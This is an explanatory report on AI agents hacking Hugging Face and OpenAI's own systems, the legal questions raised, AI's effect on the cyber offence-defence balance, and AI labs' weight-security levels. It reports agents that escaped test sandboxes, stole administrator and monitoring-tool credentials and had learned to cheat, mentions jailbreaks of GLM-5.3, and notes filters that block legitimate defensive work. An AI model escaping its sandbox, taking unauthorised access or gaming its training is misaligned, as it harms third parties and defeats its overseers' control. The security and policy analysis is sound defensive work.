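Investigators also had a written record of the agents' reasoning, which human intruders don't leave. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of AI models, which OpenAI provided free, to study one week of the agents' activity. Only the company that runs the agents has such a record, and it may be incomplete. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI had not kept about 10% of the agents' logs.

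The organisation under suspicion holds the best evidence that nobody ordered an attack. OpenAI shared a lot of this evidence. A government whose hackers had been caught could also claim that a test had gone wrong, and outsiders would struggle to disprove this without seeing the logs.

### Who is legally responsible

Rep. Lieu's office points out in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that what the agents did would be a felony if a person had done it. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, covers people who knowingly access a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI did not find out that its agents were responsible until a week after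 Hugging Face had removed them.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports about the incident would make them read like an indictment with a confession attached. US courts can hold a company criminally responsible for what its employees knowingly do at work, but an agent isn't an employee. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official quoted in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), thinks it would be "pretty hard" to attribute an agent's intentions to the company that runs it.

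Other former prosecutors disagree about what to do. Leonard Bailey, who led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not rely on the 1986 Act for these cases. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the department has laws it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly. The 1986 Act would be an awkward choice because it covers reckless damage only when the access itself was intentional.

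Current officials have shown little interest in bringing such a case. FBI director Kash Patel suggested in September that the bureau would pursue people who build models to commit crimes, which would exclude OpenAI. Attorney General Todd Blanche said only that the Justice Department would investigate anyone in AI who broke criminal law. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports an inquiry by California's attorney general but no criminal charges as of 13 October.

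Companies can less easily claim surprise after each incident. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI and security, told Johnson that only the first company this happened to could say it hadn't known its agents might do such a thing. Even OpenAI might struggle to say so about the July incident, since one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May. But knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from knowing about a particular break-in, so Kajunju's point does more to show carelessness than a crime under the existing Act.

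#### Suing for damages

Carelessness is mostly a matter for civil courts, where victims can seek money without proving that anyone meant to harm them. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, expects the company that operates an agent to be fully liable, even if another company made the model. *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (Rutherford, 2026) cites AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026 that stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care.

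Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies, with some hesitation, to a tiger's owner who doesn't lock the cage. Nelson was describing negligence, where the owner pays for being careless. But US courts have traditionally made owners of wild animals pay even if they locked the cage, under a rule called strict liability. Ohm wants Congress to apply strict liability to AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The research group LawAI had earlier recommended it for certain harms from misused AI, including attacks on critical infrastructure.

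Strict liability would especially help victims of agent-run attacks, because they wouldn't have to prove the company was careless, which would require its internal records. The objection is that a careful company would pay as much as a careless one when something went wrong.

Courts may get few chances to settle this question. Hugging Face has chosen not to sue, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI does face at least one lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

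Some victims may never learn whom to sue. AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require companies to report only the most serious incidents, such as those that kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. *Media Monitor* says OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose its agents' attacks.

#### A bill that replaces intent with care

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). According to 葉 (2026) in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable if it knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, but failed to take reasonable precautions.

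In July, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents. It could hardly deny knowing that they could hack, because it was testing how well they did it. A court would only have to decide whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable, and its decision to continue the test after the 27 June alert would look bad.

Anthropic's cases would be harder, because an outside company had set up the test environments and Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Bailey also doubts that rewriting the 1986 Act would help, since such laws are supposed to apply equally to every technology.

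### Defences that assume a human pace

Many security routines allow hours or days for a response. Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln called Hugging Face's slow response to its own alerts "the exact gap between seeing and stopping". OpenAI had a similar gap on 19 July, when five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through the simulated network Zero Energy took slightly less time.

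Keys that expire after a day help against a criminal who steals one and sells it the following week, but they would have done little at Hugging Face, where agents gained administrator rights in about half a day. Expiry helps even less once intruders can issue keys themselves, as the agents could inside OpenAI. Slow repairs are also riskier. On 19 July, agents looked up a recently published Linux flaw, adapted the public exploit to OpenAI's machines and took control of one.

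Agents also produce far more alerts than people do. Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits told The Next Web that the hard part used to be recognising a sophisticated attack, but may now be "pulling the real attack out of the noise". The noise can help a defender, because thousands of failed attempts are easy to spot. But a criminal would tell agents to be quiet. Nico Waisman, security chief at the AI hacking company XBOW, pointed out that these agents had no reason to be quiet because nobody had asked them to be.

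Elastic recommends watching for results, such as a program reading stored credentials or contacting an unusual address, because these reveal an intruder whatever tool it uses. Kahn reports that many security experts would treat agents like employees who might turn against the company, with limited access and constant monitoring. Monitoring can keep up with an agent only if software can also cut off access without waiting for a person. Companies have been reluctant to allow this because the software will sometimes lock out an honest engineer during an urgent repair.

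## Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

Defenders can use AI too, so faster attacks don't necessarily lead to more break-ins. So far, AI seems to help defenders most at companies that write their own software and can update it automatically, and attackers most when their targets take weeks or months to install a fix.

A criminal can use an AI model to find flaws in a web browser and exploit them, and the browser's maker can use the same model to find and fix them. The outcome depends on who finds a flaw first and how long the fix takes to reach every copy of the browser.

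The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people measure it in many ways, such as by cost or damage, and suggests that an overall verdict would not be much use. It is easier to judge which side AI helps more for a particular kind of victim over a particular period.

### A model of the search for flaws

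Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) examines what happens when both sides put much more effort into finding flaws. In its model, a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of zero-days is A × (N − D)/N.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If the attacker and the defender each find 10, the defender has missed 90% of the flaws, so the attacker can expect about 9 of its 10 to be zero-days, or flaws the defender doesn't know about. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect about 25 zero-days. The number falls back to about 9 if each finds 90, and to zero if each finds all 100. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

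The model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. In practice, if they use similar AI systems, they would probably find many of the same flaws. This helps defenders, because more of the flaws they fix would be ones that attackers would have found. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but programmers add them all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them.

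A further assumption fits reality worst: that a flaw is useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. Once the maker knows about a flaw, it is no longer a zero-day, but it still works on every machine without the fix. If defenders fix only a share *f* of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, the formula becomes A × (1 − f × D/N). The table shows how many flaws the attacker can then expect to use:

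| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Defenders fix all they find | Defenders fix half | Defenders fix 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 46.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 86 |

When both sides search harder, the attacker's total falls only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find, and do so in time. The 14% in the last column is a real figure from early in Anthropic's programme for defenders. By 22 May 2026, open-source projects had fixed that share of the serious flaws reported to them.

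### What defenders have found and fixed

That programme, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026. Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, but did not release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in about a month the company and these partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations.

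Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is probably the best example of what early access can do. It fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox 148 with help from an older Claude model. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* puts Mozilla's total for April at 423 security fixes, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla employs engineers who know the code, and Firefox downloads its updates automatically.

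Many open-source projects depend on volunteers. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 such projects. By 22 May, it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects, which had fixed 75 of them. That count was early, since projects usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. By contrast, companies that checked their own code with a public Claude model fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

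Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public records in September. Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings by then. Its list of individual flaws marked 202 as fixed, while its dashboard gave 421, which is still less than 2% of the findings. Most of the rest had not reached the software's maintainers, because people have to check each finding first.

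Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. If the partners' 10,000 flaws were rated the same way, many may be less serious than their ratings suggest. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but the figures come from Anthropic's own list.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* complains that Anthropic withholds the details and expects people to trust it. Publishing details of unfixed flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic has a good reason to wait. The company could still explain why its two counts of fixed flaws differ.

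Garrity found that 18 flaws had been fixed before Anthropic reported them. So different searchers sometimes find the same flaws, which helps defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. But an attacker could also find a flaw while it is in Anthropic's queue.

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. It started in May with three levels of access, according to the news site CyberScoop. The middle level, Trusted Access for Cyber, was for security professionals doing defensive work, and OpenAI reserved its most capable hacking model for the top level. OpenAI also says its scanning tool, Codex Security, has examined more than 30,000 codebases, and that human reviewers have marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed. That total isn't comparable with Anthropic's count of serious flaws, since it may include many minor ones.

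AI can also help a company after a break-in. Following its July breach, Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions, work out the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days. AI also helped it notice the attack, but only after the intruders had administrator rights.

### From a published fix to a working exploit

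Attackers can study a software fix to find the flaw it repairs. Claude Mythos Preview can turn recent fixes into exploits, which matters mainly because people are slow to install them. Mozilla also publishes changes to Firefox's code before it releases the version that contains them. In a test reported in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), the model produced its first exploit in just under an hour, 18 days before the fixed version would have been released.

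The same team's eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model use, or about $2,000 each. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, typically takes a week to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's computers and forces a restart only on day 11. Attackers used to be slow as well. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix that would have stopped it, so a company that installed updates once a month would have been safe.

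Attackers no longer need a restricted model to turn published security fixes into attacks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000, and the fastest took 12 hours.

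The $1,000 does not include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on their Firefox research, so a criminal starting from nothing might pay much more for the first exploit than for the second. The attacks on the latest versions also needed another flaw that nobody had published, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the team reported it. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. The team makes no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers overall.

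Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws with AI in the spring, but by the autumn attackers could use AI to turn its fixes into attacks on users who had not yet received them. Mozilla now updates Firefox every week, which is fast for the industry, but GLM-5.3 can turn a fix into an attack in less time. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping each fix private until it is ready to ship. That is awkward for open-source projects, whose volunteers normally discuss and review changes in public.

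#### Machines that nobody updates

Xiao and colleagues expect the most harm to systems that are hard to update, such as factory controls and medical devices. An operator may have to wait for a planned shutdown, or for the manufacturer to issue an update if no one else can change the software. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), on organisations that lag behind in security, notes that there are already more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit, and agents add to that capacity.

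Updating faster also carries risk. Companies test updates and install them in stages because a faulty one can do as much damage as an intruder. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. A hospital that skips its tests to install a fix the same day lowers its risk of a break-in but raises its risk of an outage, which it may reasonably fear more.

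Some protections avoid this choice. Anthropic recommends measures that work even when a flaw hasn't been fixed, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping complete logs. Xiao and colleagues suggest rewriting important components in programming languages that rule out whole classes of memory errors. This reduces the number of urgent fixes. Rewriting old software usually takes years, but AI is making it faster.

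### How long the head start lasts

Early access helps defenders only until attackers have a comparable model. Criminals can't download Mythos Preview, but they can download open-weight models, so defenders have roughly as long as those models take to catch up with closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry calculated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a shorter average lag of four months for AI abilities in general.

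The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its own tests to measure how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier on cyber tasks. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from separate hacking tasks, and the seven-month figure comes from attacks on simulated networks, for which AISI had fewer tests.

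The gap has roughly held since then, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and the model did about as well on three new test networks as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June. Neither completed the hardest network. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

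Finding and fixing a flaw can take up all of a defender's six-month head start. If a defender finds a flaw on the first day and the software's maker takes the full 90 days to fix it, users have about three months to install the fix before attackers can download a comparable model. If the defender needs four months to find the flaw, the fix may arrive a month after that model does.

The lag is also roughly an upper limit on defenders' head start. An attacker might steal a closed model or get past its safeguards, and people at the company that trains an open-weight model can use it before anyone else. In August, Z.ai tried to give defenders a little more time by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and letting selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An open-source project takes about that long,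 on average, to fix a single serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that restricting access can no longer keep these abilities from attackers. The cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had just warned that AI is shortening the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it. Uren is right that restrictions don't last, but the debate isn't moot, because Mozilla used the months of restricted access to fix hundreds of flaws that no later model can exploit in an updated browser.

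If AI companies keep sharing each stronger closed model with defenders first, well-run software makers could stay several months ahead of attackers indefinitely. But for machines that nobody updates, this only delays the day when criminals can attack them cheaply.

### When safeguards stop the defender

Hugging Face first tried to analyse its attack logs with leading commercial models, but the requests contained large numbers of real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

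Criminals like GLM-5.2 for some of the same reasons. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes discussions on Russian-language forums about how easy the model is to jailbreak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks in a test by the safety group SaferAI.

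Defenders and attackers often send the same requests, so a filter that judges only the request must either hinder both or help both. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its filters can block legitimate defensive work, and it addresses this by checking who is asking.

Since August, Daybreak has offered approved defenders two kinds of access. With Daybreak Blue, they can use GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen hacking requests, for work such as investigating a break-in. With Daybreak Red, they can use models that OpenAI has trained specially for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's test on advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its filters on and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests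 because the main obstacle was GPT-5.6 Sol's trained refusals.

An identity check helps only people who have enrolled. Hugging Face has not said whether it had applied to any such programme before July. A company that has just discovered an intruder can't easily wait for approval, and a volunteer who maintains a small project may never apply. Approved accounts also become worth stealing, which is presumably why OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September.

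Training a model for defenders can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on defensive AI may also speed up offensive AI. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a likely example, since OpenAI trained it to find zero-days and build exploit chains.

Filters on closed models matter most for tasks that open-weight models can't yet do. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but their result fits that of Ament and colleagues, who met no refusals from GLM-5.3. An attacker whom Claude refuses can therefore switch to GLM-5.3 for anything it does well enough.

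Once open-weight models catch up with closed ones, the filters on closed models will mostly inconvenience honest users, which is a reason to loosen them as the gap narrows. The argument against loosening them is that many criminals are lazy or inexperienced and use whatever is at hand. One intruder, for example, ran Claude Code and Codex on a hacked server. Companies can ban such people from their services, but not from models they have downloaded. Hugging Face advises defenders to test a capable model on their own machines before they need it.

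### Which side each measure favours

| Measure | Whom it favours | Over what period |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to a restricted model | Defenders who get access | About four to seven months, though flaws fixed in that time stay fixed |
| Publishing a fix before users can install it | Attackers | From hours after publication until the last machine has the fix |
| Fast automatic updates | Defenders | Lasting, with an outage when an update is faulty |
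| Filters that judge only the request | Defenders overall, though they hinder some of them | While closed models are well ahead of open-weight ones |
| Identity checks | Enrolled defenders | While the restricted model is stronger than anything attackers can download |
| Releasing a strong open-weight model | Attackers first, then defenders who have prepared to use it | Attackers keep the advantage wherever known flaws stay unfixed |
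| Using AI to sort alerts and logs | Defenders | From the first day of use |
| Rewriting software in safer languages | Defenders | Little benefit at first, then a lasting one |

AI could also raise the share of flaws that defenders fix in time, which matters greatly in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Anthropic's scanning tool already proposes a fix for each flaw it finds. If maintainers could trust these fixes after a quick check, volunteers would no longer be so far behind. But someone would still have to install the fixes, and the owner of a ten-year-old hospital scanner may have no way to do that.

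## How well are AI companies protected, and what would be enough?

Most AI companies that have published security promises aim to stop criminals and dishonest staff. Stopping a foreign state that makes the company a top target is much harder. RAND concluded in 2024 that this was not yet possible, and an industry group hopes to make it possible by 2028 or 2029.

### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 RAND study that sorted attackers into five classes also described a security level to match each class. These levels are the usual standard for judging AI companies' security, and each includes everything in the levels below it.

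| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A second proof of identity at login, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, rewards for reporting vulnerabilities |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access to the weights, software that makes them hard to copy, two independent layers of defence |
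| 4 | Standard state operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority state operations | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight independent layers |

RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study and presents the levels as benchmarks, not a formal standard. The experts mostly agreed about Levels 1 and 2 but disagreed far more about the top two. Some thought the Level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are therefore a good guide to whether a company has done the basics, but less reliable on what would stop a state.

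Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights through a forgotten copy or a bribed engineer. Level 2 doesn't cover insiders at all, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. RAND also mostly assumes that a hostile state is foreign. A company's weights are much harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services want them and can use state power to get them.

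In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the levels to training methods. Their central principle is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the part of the research they need.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed draft requirements for Level 5, written with input from senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. It concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that a company could later reach Level 5 within six months of deciding to. It is meant mainly for companies that are close to automating AI research. Such a company might earn more by using its best model in-house than by selling access to it, and rival states would badly want a copy.

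### What companies have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. Eleven of them, all except the South Korean company Naver, made some promise about protecting weights. These are the promises of the best-known companies:

| Company | Promise in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protection against most attackers, including criminal groups and its own staff, for models above a set level of capability |
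| OpenAI | Layered defences, access limits and audits for models with "High" capability, and extra controls during development for "Critical" ones |
| Google DeepMind | RAND's Level 2 for models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons, Level 3 for those that greatly speed up AI research |
| Microsoft | Protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders for high-risk models |
| Meta | Access for only a few experts to the riskiest models, with protection as far as is "commercially practicable" |
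| Amazon | Encrypted model data, isolated networks and hardware keys for staff |
| xAI | Security that already stops "a motivated non-state actor" |

None of the twelve companies is Chinese. Several leading Chinese companies release their weights, so they have less reason to guard their finished models, but they still have customer data, training methods and unreleased models to protect.

AI companies' security promises are hard to compare because they don't all use the same scale. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, has its own four-level scale. At its Level 2, theft should be "highly unlikely" even by state-backed attackers. That much protection would be at least Level 4 on RAND's scale.

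Some of the promises also give companies a lot of discretion. Meta's wording allows it to decide based on cost how much protection a dangerous model gets. Google DeepMind recommends Level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research, but says the whole field must adopt it. This is reasonable, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. But if every company waits for the others, none will reach Level 4.

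Fortune (2026) reports that, under OpenAI's policy, if a model reaches "Critical" capability, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards and security standards. Specifying a standard is much quicker than meeting it, but another passage in the policy also requires safeguards while such a model is in development.

Companies also rewrite their policies. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but its *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1. OpenAI began rewriting its policy in August 2026.

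A promise shows only what a company intends. Some companies, including Amazon and xAI, describe security they say they already have, but these descriptions are weak evidence of how well it works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that protection varies across the industry and may not be enough against sophisticated attackers. It cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. It also notes that intruders have got into Microsoft's email systems, even though Microsoft has far more security staff than most AI companies.

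### What staff say about OpenAI

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had been warning about its security since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The story, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (carried by AsiaOne, 2026), reports that staff told senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

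Their main example was OpenAI's central code repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository was large and confusing, which may once have put intruders off, but an AI agent can search it quickly.

OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. It said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its central repository contains neither model weights nor critical details of its models. People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal after Hacktron's break-in said that the central repository contained algorithmic secrets. An outside auditor could settle this by inspecting the repository, but neither side has published enough for anyone else to judge.

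The five sources are anonymous, and former employees may have grievances. But Hacktron confirmed part of their account in July, when its researchers used one employee's login to reach the central repository.

Insiders are a problem too. On 13 October, the US Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors accuse Alfozan of hiding a recording device in toilet paper in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, Alfozan also used an internal AI tool to look up which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was recruiting for a new AI company. No court has yet ruled on the accusations.

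OpenAI itself found the device, which supports its claim that its security programme works. But limits on network traffic can't stop a microphone from recording conversations. An AI tool that helps staff search a company's documents will also help a spy search them, unless it shows each person only the documents they could already open.

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story in The Straits Times, reports that months before the July attack on Hugging Face, two employees emailed senior executives to say that security was inadequate. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time.

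OpenAI may look worse than its competitors partly because its staff have talked to journalists, and a company whose staff keep quiet isn't necessarily safer. Outsiders used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a contractor's login, DeepSeek left a database open to anyone, and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta all entered real companies' systems during tests. Each case shows one failure and very little about the company's everyday security.

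### What OpenAI has changed since July

In August, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. It also announced stronger sandboxes, networks that keep models off the internet, fewer privileges, better logs and continuous security testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that had taught its agents to cheat. OpenAI said it would run smaller ones first to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

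These changes didn't fully solve the problem. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says a research model gained limited internet access in September, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. Its most advanced training now runs with no live internet access, and its strongest models constantly test the barriers around them. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

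Cutting the internet connection directly addresses how the agents got out in July. The fast halt helps less than it seems to, because someone has to order it first. On 19 July staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, and on 27 June they decided not to stop them.

A security team's authority matters as much as engineering. RAND's Level 4 includes a security team with the power to refuse when other teams want it to compromise on security. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives evidently didn't have that power. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote of AI companies' leaders: "It is more important to them to move fast than to be secure". The pauses in August and September are evidence that leaders don't always put speed first, though both came after something had gone wrong.

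OpenAI also announced a "security sprint" on 2 November, in which outside researchers from Cathedral Systems will work with its teams and models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

### Why the layers have to be independent

RAND asks for two, four or eight independent layers of defence because any barrier sometimes fails. Suppose a company has three barriers around its weights, and each fails to stop an attacker 5% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail 0.05³ = 0.0125% of the time, or once in 8,000 attempts.

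That sounds safe, but AI agents make attempts cheap. The chance that at least one of 10,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.000125)^10,000, or about 71%. The same calculation for other numbers of barriers gives:

| Independent barriers | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 10,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | Almost certain |
| 2 (RAND's Level 3) | 1 in 400 | Almost certain |
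| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 71% |
| 4 (RAND's Level 4) | 1 in 160,000 | 6% |
| 8 (RAND's Level 5) | 1 in 26 billion | 1 in 2.6 million |

The 5% is invented, and real barriers differ widely, but the table shows why two good barriers can be inadequate against an attacker whose agents cost little to run. Detecting failed attempts also reduces the risk. If the company with three barriers shuts the attacker out after 100 attempts, the chance of a break-in falls from 71% to about 1.2%.

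A single shared credential can defeat all of these barriers. Suppose one administrator key opens every barrier, and an attacker steals it in 1% of attempts. Attempts would then succeed at least 1% of the time, about 80 times as often as with three independent barriers. Adding five more barriers that open with the same key wouldn't lower that 1% minimum.

Hugging Face had a weakness of this kind in July, when agents stole the credential for a shared account with full administrator rights. Inside OpenAI, agents read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Monitoring is supposed to catch intruders who have passed the other layers of defense, but it isn't a separate layer if they can log in to it.

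Barriers can also fail together because they share a flaw. For connections between buildings, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data.

A stronger AI model can weaken every barrier at once. If each of the three barriers fails 10% of the time instead of 5%, an attempt is eight times as likely to succeed, and at least one of 10,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed. A company would therefore have to recalculate these odds each time attackers got a better model.

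### What the main measures cost

#### People with access

RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some said a company couldn't secure the weights without cutting access to a few dozen people at most, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests a compromise in which researchers run experiments through software that doesn't let them copy the weights. This software takes time to build and may not support unusual experiments.

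Thiergart and colleagues go further and would keep the weights in "enclaves" where only tested and approved code can run. A researcher who can now change a line of code and try again within a minute might have to wait for approval each time. This would especially slow down people who study how models work internally, including many safety researchers, because they need direct access to the weights.

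The same draft sorts staff into five tiers. Staff in the lowest tier get basic background checks. For the top tiers, the company interviews the person and their references, monitors their work closely and restricts which jobs they can take afterwards. Nobody works alone in the most sensitive areas. RAND's Level 4 adds occasional tests of employees' honesty.

Checks like these slow down hiring and can make colleagues suspicious of each other. They would probably burden researchers from abroad most, and American AI companies employ many of them. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to resist a major state without its own government's help. A foreign government can recruit someone years after they pass the checks, which is why the draft includes continued monitoring.

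#### Networks and chips

Limits on outgoing data can lengthen a theft from hours to months. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits are extremely useful and cause honest users little trouble, while others thought they don't work and would badly disrupt normal business.

For Level 5, Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on each enclave's connection, with staff carrying any larger transfer on encrypted drives. This could make it impossible to train one model across several data centres, because the centres have to exchange huge amounts of data during training. One idea, which they call speculative, is for the centres to swap updates by drive once a day.

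A Level 5 network has no connection to the outside world, so it can't serve customers. It suits a model that a company trains and uses only in-house. RAND says companies need new technology to sell access to a model and still meet Level 5.

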